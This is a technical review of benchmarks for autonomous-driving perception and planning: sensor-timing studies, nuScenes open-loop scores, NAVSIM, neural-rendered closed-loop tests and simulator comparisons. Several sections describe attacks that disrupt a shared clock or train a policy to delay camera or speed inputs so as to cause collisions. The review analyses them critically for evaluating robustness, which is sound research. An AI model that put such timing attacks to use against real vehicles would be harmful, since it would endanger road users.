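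KITTI's usual rule for cars requires an overlap of 0.7, and a box four metres long falls below that once it is 0.71 m out of place. If the test vehicle drives past parked cars at slightly more than 25 km/h, a delay of 100 ms is enough for every one of them to count as a miss, even though the network has detected them and its boxes are less than a metre off. A loss of 88.5% therefore does not mean that the network failed to detect nearly nine cars in ten.

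BEVFusion scored lowest when Shahriar and colleagues delayed both of its streams by one frame, even though the streams were still synchronized with each other. The tracker's accuracy, by contrast, fell by only 1.4% when both streams were five frames late, but by 60.5% when each had its own random delay. A tracker whose output is half a second old should also do badly against current labels, so the tracking test probably did not penalize old output in the same way. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that detection depends mainly on lidar and tracking mainly on cameras, but the difference between the detection and tracking results may come partly from the scoring.

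Kuhse and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by stating their reference, which was the output of the same software on perfectly aligned KITTI data. With readings up to 100 ms away from a common instant, detected objects were on average 0.27 m out of position. The F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. With readings up to 600 ms away, the average position error was 0.40 m and the F1 score was 0.65. These results are milder than the DejaVu figures but do not contradict them, because many of the delays were shorter than the limit and the two studies tested different software.

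Finkenzeller and colleagues compared four detection networks on four drives from KITTI. The table shows the share of objects each network detected as the car made a long left turn past parked cars at about 30 km/h.

| Network | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | Lidar 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Frustum ConvNet | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| EPNet | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
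| VirConv-L | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

They conclude that lidar delays do more harm than camera delays, as Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues (2024) had found in *Sync or Sink?*. This table shows that clearly only for EPNet. For CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet, camera delays did nearly as much harm.

VirConv-L is suspiciously robust to delayed lidar data. It still detected 85% of the objects when the lidar data were 1.6 seconds old, by which time the test vehicle had travelled about 13 m. Finkenzeller and colleagues credit its design, which combines the raw data early, but they tested only one network of this kind. Another possible explanation is that the "camera" data still contained current lidar distances. VirConv-L converts camera images into artificial three-dimensional points using a network that normally also takes lidar measurements, so this would have happened if the researchers prepared the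 points before they delayed the lidar.

A longer delay can improve the score. On the motorway drive, EPNet detected 55% of the objects when the camera was 400 ms late and 79% when it was 1,600 ms late. Finkenzeller and colleagues attribute such increases to a second car reaching the place where the old image shows the first. Detection does not depend on which car it is, so the old image matches the new sweep.

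Recordings also limit which delays researchers can test. Finkenzeller and colleagues needed consecutive labelled frames, which they could get from KITTI only every 200 ms. They rejected simulated data because the simulators did not reproduce how strongly surfaces reflect the laser, and some of the networks use this information. Kuhse and colleagues wanted steps of 5 ms, so they had a neural network generate the missing camera images and interpolated the lidar boxes. Their test of small delays on a real drive therefore relies largely on artificial data.

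### Tests on a network and in a simulated city

To test whether the attack works on real network equipment, Shahriar and colleagues connected four small computers by automotive Ethernet. One replayed images from KITTI, another replayed the lidar sweeps, and a third paired images and sweeps whose timestamps were within 0.1 s of each other. The fourth, the attacker, disturbed the clock that the others shared. Before the attack, the true capture times of paired readings also stayed within 0.1 s of each other. During the attack, they repeatedly differed by much more, although the timestamps still matched. The published results from this testbed cover only timing, so the evidence for lost detections comes from the offline tests.

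The researchers also ran the driving software Autoware in a simulated district of Tokyo and replaced current lidar data with older data. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck at an intersection and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The old data also disturbed the car's estimate of its own position, and the car ran into the kerb.

These runs show that the fault can propagate through tracking, planning and control and cause a crash. Shahriar and colleagues describe individual cases and give no collision rate, so the frequency of such crashes can't be determined from these runs. Because the simulated car detected objects mainly by lidar and used its camera for traffic lights, the crashes provide evidence about outdated lidar data but little about mismatches between lidar and camera. Shahriar and colleagues have not tested the attack on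 a physical vehicle.

### STA and its attack budget

Xiong and Chang measured collision rates in closed-loop simulation. Their driving policies, which don't use lidar, receive a camera image and a short list of numbers (the car's speed and the next points on its route) and return steering and throttle commands. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. At each step, the attacker may replace either the image or the numbers with the version from ten steps earlier, up to a limit of 30 replacements per episode.

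The attacker is a trained policy. At each step it receives the current observation, the command the driving policy would normally give, and the number of interventions left. It first decides whether to intervene, and if so, which input to delay. Training rewards it only for collisions, so it has to learn when to use its limited interventions.

The choice of input depends on two things: how strongly the policy responds to that input and how much the input has changed in ten steps. For small changes, the effect on the command is roughly

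$$\Delta a\approx J_m\,\big(z^{(m)}_{t-10}-z^{(m)}_t\big),$$

where z is the policy's internal representation of input m and J_m is its sensitivity to that representation. Delaying the speed reading of a car at constant speed achieves nothing, because the old value equals the new one. If the car has just braked from 10 to 6 m/s, the same delay gives the policy a speed that is 4 m/s too high. Xiong and Chang suggest that the numbers are often the more vulnerable input, but they do not report how often the attacker chose them.

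They tested policies trained with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and SAC, and with DARRL, a method designed to withstand altered inputs. A fourth policy uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2 |
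| Delay of one input at random times | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Delay of all inputs at random times | 12.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| PGD changes at learned times | 16.8 | 16.8 | **32.2** | 2 |
| STA | **35.6** | **18.2** | 18.6 | **62** |

Against PPO, STA caused more than twice as many collisions as the strongest alternative, which used PGD to alter the inputs. With 50 episodes for each of five random seeds, this difference is far too large to be chance. STA's advantage against SAC could be chance, since 1.4 percentage points correspond to only three or four episodes. With 250 episodes, every rate should be a multiple of 0.4%, but 18.2%, 18.6% and 32.2% are not, so either the number of episodes varied or the table contains errors.

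The vision-language policy gives the clearest evidence that the timing of delays matters. Delaying its images at random about 30 times per episode caused no collisions, while STA delayed them 27 times on average and caused collisions in 62% of episodes. PGD had almost no effect on the same policy, which supports Xiong and Chang's conclusion that a policy can withstand altered inputs and still be vulnerable to delayed ones.

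The other headline result, that STA needed 17.8% fewer interventions against PPO, could simply be due to the higher collision rate. A collision ends the episode, so the attacker cannot use the rest of its budget. STA's average of 24.2 interventions is what one would get if it used all 30 in every episode without a collision and about 14 in the others. Even 24 interventions affect nearly half the steps in a full episode, so the budget is hardly tight.

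The delay is also hard to compare with those in the recordings, because Xiong and Chang do not give the length of a step. At 0.05 s per step, ten steps would last half a second, as long as DejaVu's longest delay on KITTI. At 0.1 s per step, they would last one second.

### From lost detections to collisions

The 88.5% loss on KITTI cannot be converted into a collision rate, because the recording continues in the same way whether or not the network detects a car. In a real vehicle, a tracker might keep estimating the object's position through a short gap in detections, or the planner might already have braked. The losses also come from a delay that lasts for the whole test, while a fault on the road may affect only a few frames.

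Simulation shows the consequences of a delay, which a recording cannot, but Xiong and Chang assume that all sensors run at one fixed, synchronized rate. The policies learned to drive on perfectly aligned inputs, and every timing error in the test comes from the attacker. A real car already has late frames like those Fan and colleagues recorded. An added delay might exceed what such a car can tolerate, or it might matter less because the car's policy has learned to cope with late data.

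The two studies hardly overlap, so they disagree about little. DejaVu tests combined camera and lidar data offline, without any driving, while STA tests policies that drive without lidar. A simulation could narrow this gap by reproducing the pattern of delays from a real car's log and then adding the attack.

### Policies trained on misaligned logs

No one has tested whether training a driving policy on slightly misaligned logs would make it more or less robust. The best available evidence concerns an object detector. Fan and colleagues trained one version on synchronized data and a second on the same data plus an extra 1.25% in which they had shifted the timing of the sensors by up to 100 ms. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

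| Training data | Test data | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized | Synchronized | 52.8 | 32.1 | 28.2 |
| Synchronized | Camera 100 ms late | 36.6 | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| 1.25% shifted data added | Synchronized | 52.4 | 30.8 | 28.5 |
| 1.25% shifted data added | Camera 100 ms late | 52.1 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Synchronized | Camera data removed | 52.9 | 30.9 | 30.1 |

Adding a little misaligned data to training restored nearly all of the lost performance and barely reduced performance on synchronized data. At about 20% misaligned data, performance fell on both synchronized and misaligned data. Part of DejaVu's effect may therefore come from training on synchronized data alone, although Fan and colleagues report no equivalent test with late lidar data.

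In the last row, the detector did about as well without any camera data as with current images, so the second version could have become robust simply by ignoring late images. That would be sensible for this detector, but it would not help a policy that needs the camera to recognize a traffic light.

These results also depend on accurate time stamps. Both versions received the time difference between each lidar or radar point and the image, so they could recognize late data. An unnoticed clock error in a log, or an attacker who falsified the time stamps, would make those differences wrong.

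An unnoticed error may also be constant, unlike the random shifts that Fan and colleagues added. Suppose the lidar data in a log are always 50 ms older than their timestamps indicate. A policy trained on this log can learn the offset as normal and do well on other recordings with the same fault. In a correctly synchronized car, the timing would differ by 50 ms from what the policy has learned. An attack that delayed the lidar by 50 ms would restore the offset from training and could make the policy drive better. The policy would then appear robust to this attack because of a fault in its training data.

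## Planners scored on nuScenes recordings and in scenes rebuilt from them

A recording with accurate boxes and synchronized sensors can still produce a misleading score if the recorded driving is too easy to predict. This happened with nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 city scenes from Boston and Singapore. Researchers use it to compare end-to-end planners, networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. In 2023, a small network with no camera input matched the best of these planners. Newer benchmarks score plans differently, and several rebuild the recorded streets so that a planner can drive through them.

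### A planner without cameras

The usual nuScenes test is open-loop. The planner receives the images from one moment, data on the car's own motion and a command (left, straight or right), and plans three seconds ahead in half-second steps. The test's main scores are displacement error, usually called L2 error on nuScenes, and collision rate, the share of plans that overlap another road user's box.

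Published L2 errors are not always comparable. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out that the code of UniAD, a well-known planner, calculates both scores differently from that of ST-P3 and VAD. UniAD's version takes the error at exactly one, two and three seconds ahead, while the other version averages all errors up to each of those times. If a plan is off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 m at its six steps, its average L2 error is 0.67 m by UniAD's method and 0.35 m by the other.

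Zhai, Feng and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a plain network on just 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and the driving command. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, against 0.37 m for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. Its collision rate was slightly higher, at 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference amounts to two or three of 4,819 samples.

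With only the past positions and headings, the network's error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration and velocity reduced it to 0.35 m, and the command accounted for the rest of the reduction. The command reveals part of the answer, because the test sets it to "left" or "right" whenever the human driver ends up more than two metres to that side three seconds later.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues objected that the past positions came from a human driver, not from the planner. They removed these positions and scored all planners with the same code. The table gives averages over the three time horizons and includes a third score they added, the share of plans that cross the edge of the road.

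| Planner | L2 error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, with the car's motion as a planner input | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD with a false speed of zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

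This happens because the car drives straight on in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, usually at a fairly steady speed, so its current motion predicts where it will be three seconds later. A network trained on such data gains little from using information about the road. The road-edge score separates the planners better, but it is also flawed, because the best result in the table belongs to a planner that treats the car as stationary and plans no movement.

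In the rows with false inputs, blank images destroyed VAD's ability to detect objects but made its planned path only 9 cm worse. Simulated snow, fog, glare and rain had similarly small effects on the path. An open-loop test of an image attack could therefore make a planner look robust because it ignores its cameras. VAD is very sensitive to a false speed, which an attacker with access to the inputs could supply, as in the attacks on recorded states in Ingolstadt.

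### Scores for consequences

These criticisms date from 2023, but nuScenes is still in use. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists it as a common open-loop benchmark, along with a newer Waymo dataset, which adds a score based on human preferences between plans. The survey treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* advises against calling a method state of the art without naming the test.

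*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares L2 errors with driving scores in the CARLA simulator for seven planners. UniAD had the lowest error and the second-lowest driving score. The rank correlation was −0.36, in the expected direction but far from statistically significant, and seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

*NAVSIM* (2024) replaced the distance to the human path with an estimate of what would happen if the car followed the plan. It uses 120 hours of recordings from nuPlan, a dataset that also has its own simulator. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second plan. A simple vehicle model then follows this plan on a map among replayed traffic. The score is

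$$\text{PDMS}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}.$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying within the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for a safe time to collision and C for comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or 0.92, whether or not it resembles the human path. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero.

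The benchmark also leaves out easy scenes. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that keeps its speed and heading scored 79%, against 91% for the human driver. After a filter removed scenes that this simple rule could solve, the rule scored 22%. A second filter removes scenes in which the human driver scores below 80%, mainly to exclude faulty annotations, though it may also exclude some hard scenes in which the human really drove badly.

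In this test, a network without cameras or lidar scored 65.6, while camera-based planners scored about 84 and the human driver 94.8, so sensor input again gave planners an advantage. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) still uses the benchmark, but the best planners have little room left to improve on it. DrivoR, the planner introduced in *Driving on Registers* (2026), scores within about a point of the human driver.

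### A small steering error over ten seconds

A four-second plan is too short to reveal some serious faults. Suppose a planner's steering is always 0.1 degrees too far to the left. The car has a wheelbase L of 2.8 m and drives at v = 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a straight road. If δ is the steering error in radians, the sideways drift after t seconds is approximately

$$y(t)\approx\frac{v^2\,\delta}{2L}\,t^2\approx0.031\,t^2\ \text{m}.$$

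The drift is 3 cm after one second, 28 cm after three, 78 cm after five and 3.1 m after ten. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 80 cm to spare on each side, so it crosses the lane marking after about five seconds and is in the next lane after ten.

An open-loop test moves the car back to the human path before every plan. Over three seconds, this planner has an ADE of 12 cm and an FDE of 28 cm, both lower than those of any planner in the table above. The test can repeat this at every frame of a ten-second recording, and the drift will never exceed 28 cm. In NAVSIM, the four-second plan ends half a metre from the human path, still within the lane, and can receive a full score.

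Whether the fault matters in a real drive depends on how the planner responds to its own errors. If it also corrects its heading and steers back by 0.2 degrees for every metre it is off course, the car settles half a metre from the middle of the lane. But a planner trained to imitate recorded drivers has had few examples of a car a metre off course, so it may make larger errors there, which take the car still further from the situations in its training data. Researchers call this compounding error, and only a closed-loop test can show it in full.

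### Traffic that follows a recording

In log replay, the tested car's position depends on its own driving, but the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and can hit it when it brakes, as often happened in the AETHER experiment. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 10 m/s, with a replayed car 15 m behind it at the same speed, and brakes at 4 m/s² for a hazard that the recorded driver passed without stopping. It stops after 2.5 seconds and 12.5 m. By then the replayed car is only 2.5 m behind, and it hits the tested car a quarter of a second later. A real driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would have stopped five metres short.

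NAVSIM therefore doesn't count certain collisions from behind as the planner's fault. This removes false alarms like the one in the example, but it also excuses a planner that brakes sharply for no reason in dense traffic. The rule may explain why a planner with only a forward view scored 83.8, almost the same as planners with cameras all around the car.

Recordings can also make a drive look safer than it would have been. Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, point out that a car's log contains only the road users its sensors could see. If the tested car takes a different path, it can drive through the spot where a pedestrian was standing behind a van, because the pedestrian isn't in the log. The simulated drive then counts as safe, even though the car would have hit the pedestrian.

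Collision results can still be misleading when the other vehicles react. Canevaro and colleagues selected human drives that had no at-fault collisions in the recorded traffic, then replayed them unchanged among vehicles controlled by a simple car-following rule. The replayed drives had at-fault collisions in about 22% of scenarios, because the human drivers had responded to the recorded vehicles and the simulated ones moved differently.

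### Moving a car into the planner's path

A camera-based planner needs new images as soon as it leaves the recorded path. Neural rendering can produce them from the recording itself. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network learns the density ρ and colour c of each point in the scene, so that images calculated from it match the recorded ones. To calculate a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through points spaced a distance d apart:

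$$\text{colour}=\sum_i T_i\big(1-e^{-\rho_i d_i}\big)c_i,\qquad T_i=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\rho_j d_j\Big).$$

T is the share of light that gets through everything in front of a point. Empty air has a density near zero and adds nothing to the colour, so almost all of the colour comes from the first solid surface, which hides whatever is behind it. Gaussian splatting, a newer and faster method, represents the scene as many small translucent blobs instead.

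The renderer learns each vehicle separately, inside its annotated box, so that moving the box moves the vehicle. An inaccurate box can therefore distort the reconstruction as well as the score.

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) used this method to stage emergencies in 14 nuScenes sequences. They removed all moving road users, then put one back on course to hit the test car after about four seconds if nobody reacted. The renderer mirrors each vehicle along its length to fill in the side that the cameras did not record. The three types of scenario are a stationary vehicle in the lane, an oncoming vehicle that has drifted into the lane, and a vehicle crossing from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times in closed loop, with small random changes.

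The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. The post-processing step adjusts a finished plan to keep it away from objects the planner has detected. The braking rule ignores the network's plan and brakes for anything UniAD detects less than two seconds ahead.

| Planner | Standing | Oncoming | Crossing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network alone | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
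| VAD, network alone | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| UniAD, with post-processing | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| VAD, with post-processing | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Braking rule | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 |

On the original recordings of the same 14 sequences, UniAD and VAD had collision rates of only 0.21% and 0.11% over three seconds. For the rebuilt scenes, Ljungbergh and colleagues both closed the loop and added emergencies that the recordings did not contain. The experiment shows that a good nuScenes score is weak evidence of how a planner will handle emergencies. Because it combined both changes, it does not show how much of the failure comes from compounding error.

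68.7% is the fairer figure for UniAD because its published version includes post-processing, unlike VAD's. Post-processing also has a drawback that NeuroNCAP doesn't measure, since its score depends only on whether and how fast the car hits the other vehicle. In the open-loop test by Li and colleagues, post-processing reduced UniAD's collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but increased the share of plans that cross the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

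The scenarios with a stationary vehicle give the clearest evidence of a planning fault. Using the same detections, the braking rule avoided the vehicle in more than 90% of runs, so UniAD's network had detected the vehicle but still planned a path into it. In the oncoming scenarios, braking can make the collision less severe but cannot prevent it. A later planner described in *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) scored 2.38 in these scenarios, compared with 1.44 for VAD with post-processing, out of a maximum of 5 for avoiding every collision.

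### Real and rendered images

A planner might also crash because the artificial images confuse it. Ljungbergh and colleagues therefore tested planners on real and rendered versions of the original sequences. With rendered images, VAD's displacement error three seconds ahead rose from 1.01 to 1.16 m and UniAD's from 1.16 to 1.24 m. These errors alone are weak evidence that the images are good enough, since a version of VAD had planned almost as well with no images. The detection results are more convincing, because UniAD's detection score was practically unchanged and it found the stationary vehicle in 97% of cases at 5 to 15 m.

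Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, found a much larger gap with the same rendering method. They tested three object detectors and one network that maps lanes and road edges on 111 daytime nuScenes scenes without heavy rain. The table gives average precision, and its last column shows the drop that remained after additional training on real images altered to look rendered.

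| Network | Real images | Rendered images | Loss | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 24% |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 32% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 14% |
| MapTRv2 (mapping) | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 12% |

The two studies differ less than they seem to. UniAD uses BEVFormer to process its images, and BEVFormer was the most robust detector here. A different detector in the same simulator might well have failed to detect the vehicle. Ljungbergh and colleagues also chose their sequences by hand, considered only objects within 30 m and excluded pedestrians, because the renderer treats every road user as rigid and so cannot reproduce pedestrians well.

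All of these figures come from camera positions on the recorded path. When Lindström and colleagues moved the camera two metres sideways, the mapping network's precision fell from 59.2 to 39.6, even after the additional training. With the camera turned 30 degrees, precision was 19.3, but training on rotated views raised it to 43.3 without any change in image quality. Much of the loss from turning the camera therefore came from the unfamiliar angle rather than from poor images, and such an angle would also lower precision in a real car.

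Additional training can make simulated results more consistent with real ones, but it also changes the network. After such training, PETR's precision on real images fell from 38.6 to 31.4. If a developer tests the retrained version but puts the original in the car, the test results are for a different network from the one in use.

### Ordinary turns in rebuilt scenes

NeuroNCAP's emergencies would challenge a human driver too, but a 90-degree turn at a junction should not. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 turns from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, three newer simulators that rebuild recorded scenes. It tested six published planners and replayed the recorded human drive as a control. A planner fails a turn if it causes a collision, leaves the road, misses the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light doesn't count as a failure.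 The table gives the NAVSIM score and the percentage of turns passed in each simulator.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Human drive | 94.6 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

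The human drive shows that most of the turns are possible in the simulators. In NAVSIM's open-loop test, AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage succeeded on 86 to 95% of turns under a stricter rule. Only about a tenth of the failures in the rebuilt scenes were at-fault collisions with a vehicle, so other vehicles contributed little to the failures there.

Small heading errors played a large part in the failed turns. Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance to junctions that a planner normally handled, and between a fifth and a third of the turns then failed. Only errors in one direction did harm, and that direction differed between planners. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. They also corrected each plan by the car's current heading error, usually less than two degrees. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while a correction of the same size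 in a random direction rescued three.

Errors compounded here too. When garage started each plan from the human driver's position, its path strayed more than half a metre from the human path within two seconds in 2 to 3% of frames inside a junction. When it continued from positions it had reached itself, it did so in 12% of them. Gao and colleagues also retrained a small part of a lane-keeping network, partly on situations that the network had driven itself into. Its pass rate in AlpaSim rose from 19 to 76%. Without those situations in its training, its pass rate on turns was 9 to 15 percentage points lower, depending on the simulator.

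Other researchers emphasize different causes, all of which could affect the same planner. According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a plan can lie close to the recorded positions and still be hard for a vehicle controller to follow. Its method for smoothing such plans won a closed-loop competition in HUGSIM. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes the problem to a mismatch in the images and a lack of feedback about long-term consequences during training, though the image mismatch was minor in its preliminary open-loop experiments.

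Results also differ between simulators. WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns in HUGSIM and 9% in AlpaSim, while Alpamayo 1.5 did better in AlpaSim. For five models, including the retrained lane-keeping network, the developers had trained or reported results on one of the benchmarks. These models passed 64% of turns on that benchmark and 36% elsewhere. The simulators differ in their turns, images and vehicle models, so these figures cannot show which difference matters most or which simulator is closest to real driving.

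HUGSIM's overall score would have hidden most of this. In 81% of its scenarios the simulator inserts extra vehicles, and in a quarter of all scenarios it steers one of them at the tested car. The replayed human drive cannot react to the extra vehicles, and it scored 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them. The score therefore mainly measures reactions to staged traffic. Garage and WA-JEPA both scored 0.46, although garage passed 51% of the turns and WA-JEPA passed 68%.

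### Pseudo-simulation and its yardstick

Rendering every image while the planner drives takes a lot of computing. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, render a limited set of images in advance. Their method, the basis of NAVSIM v2, has two stages:

1. The planner receives real images and makes a four-second plan. A simple simulation follows the plan, with other vehicles that react, and gives a score s₁ and an end position.
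2. The planner then receives rendered images from several positions around the place the human driver had reached after four seconds. They are 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m on each side, and 5 m apart along the road. It makes a new four-second plan from each.

The second-stage score s₂ is an average that gives most weight to the positions closest to where the first plan ended. A position at distance r has the weight

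$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=0.1,$$

and the final score is s₁ × s₂. Suppose the first plan ends 10 cm to the right of the human path. If r is in metres, the view from the human path gets 60% of the weight, the view 0.5 m to the right 28%, the view 0.5 m to the left 10% and all others about 1%. A planner that scores 0.9 in the first stage and does perfectly from the human path and to its left, but leaves the road from every position on the right, gets about 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

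This detects some failures to recover that scoring a single plan would miss, but it does not reproduce a continuous drive. The rendered views take their heading from human driving, not from the planner's first plan. In the steering example, the car would be 0.5 m off course after four seconds and pointing 1.4 degrees to the left. The second stage removes the heading error, so the total drift after eight seconds is 1 m instead of 2 m. Small heading errors caused many of the failed turns in *LaWanle*. The method also discards starting positions that already break a traffic rule, so it never tests recovery from outside the road.

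Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners with pseudo-simulation and compared the results with the planners' scores in eight-second closed-loop drives. A straight-line fit to the pseudo-simulation scores explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best single-stage method. Pseudo-simulation required 13 plans per scene on average, while the closed-loop drive required 80.

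This comparison used the nuPlan simulator as its reference, not real driving. nuPlan has no camera images and gives planners the exact positions of all road users, so the correlation supports the two-stage design but provides no evidence about the rendered images. The two scores also have similar formulas, which makes some agreement likely. *NAVSIM* used the same simulator to validate its original score, and the correlations in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* depend on the CARLA simulator. Cao and colleagues state that they do not claim a correlation with real-world performance.

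A separate check of the images used one planner trained only on real data. Its planning score was 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on images rendered from the same positions, but 44.2 on the displaced second-stage views. Rendering alone lowered the score only slightly, although the planner became clearly worse at recognizing roads and vehicles. The displaced views also show a later moment, so part of the larger drop may come from harder traffic situations.

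A score labelled "NAVSIM v2" can mean two things. In March 2026, DrivoR scored 54.5 on the official two-stage leaderboard, which uses difficult scenes. Gao and colleagues give it 90.1 under the v2 formula. The higher score probably comes from applying that formula to the older test scenes without the second stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage.

### New cities and disturbed steering

*Shift & Drift*, by Canevaro and colleagues, uses no images. It runs in the nuPlan simulator, which gives planners the position of every road user, so a failure cannot come from rendering or perception. One part of the benchmark tests planners in new places by converting drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 scenarios, with many more pedestrians and cyclists than in nuPlan. Filming from above also avoids the problem of hidden road users.

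The other part disturbs the car's acceleration and steering rate while it drives. In one version, the disturbance changes at random at every step. In another, it fades gradually, with a correlation time of half a second, as a crosswind might. The persistent disturbance x follows

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\theta x_k\,\Delta t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\varepsilon_k,\qquad \theta=2\ \text{s}^{-1},$$

where ε is a random number from a standard bell curve and σ sets the strength. The table gives scores out of 100, in replayed traffic except in the last column.

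| Planner | nuPlan | nuPlan, strong persistent disturbance | New cities | New cities, reactive vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 49.4 |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 63.0 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 49.4 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.9 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 70.3 |
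| Replayed human drive | 96.4 | – | 90.7 | 71.6 |

Persistent disturbances lowered scores more than random ones of the same nominal strength. PlanTF scored 52.0 with the strong random disturbance and 42.7 with the persistent one. For equal σ, the persistent disturbance is typically only half as large at any given moment, since its standard deviation is σ/√(2θ) = σ/2. It has a greater effect because it lasts longer, as in the steering example. The strong setting changes the steering rate by about nine degrees per second, and Canevaro and colleagues present it as a stress test rather than a model of real hardware.

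CaRL learned by trial and error in simulation, so it practiced recovering from its own mistakes. It was also trained on a reward close to the benchmark's score, an advantage that might not carry over to other measures. In the new cities with replayed traffic, CaRL and PDM-Closed both avoided at-fault collisions in 89.25% of scenarios. CaRL's 24.5-point lead therefore came mainly from making more progress, while PDM-Closed often stopped or crept along.

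The traffic model changed the planners' ranking in the new cities. PLUTO came fourth in replayed traffic, but scored 26 points higher and came second when the other vehicles reacted. Pedestrians and cyclists apparently follow their recordings in both versions, which is a serious limitation for a benchmark meant to test encounters with them.

The scoring rules differ too. Under nuPlan's original limits, the human drives in the new cities scored about 65, because the limits classed normal driving in narrow, crowded streets as dangerous. Canevaro and colleagues loosened them until the human score was about 90. A car may now go up to 3 m beyond the drivable area, compared with 0.3 m originally, and the minimum time to collision is half a second instead of one. The planners' scores still fell sharply. How much of the drop comes from unfamiliar roads, from more pedestrians or from different driving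 habits remains untested.

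## Simulated failures repeated on a test track and with model cars

None of these planners drove a physical car, so some of their failed turns and staged collisions in simulation may be false alarms. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated cases with a full-size car and a pedestrian dummy, but completed only 23 runs. Two later studies used model cars, which are cheap to crash, so they could run more tests and replace real parts of the set-up with simulated ones.

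### A hesitating pedestrian

Fremont and colleagues tested a 2018 Lincoln at GoMentum Station, a closed site in California. The car had a lidar and three cameras and ran Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The team also built a digital copy of the site from lidar scans and photographs, and ran the same software in it using the LGSVL simulator.

In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, stops partway and then walks on. The cases differ only in the delay between the car's start and the pedestrian's (7 to 15 seconds), the distance she walks before stopping (4 to 7 m) and how long she stops (1 to 3 seconds). The researchers simulated 1,294 random combinations and counted a crossing as unsafe if the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 26 cases (2%) were unsafe.

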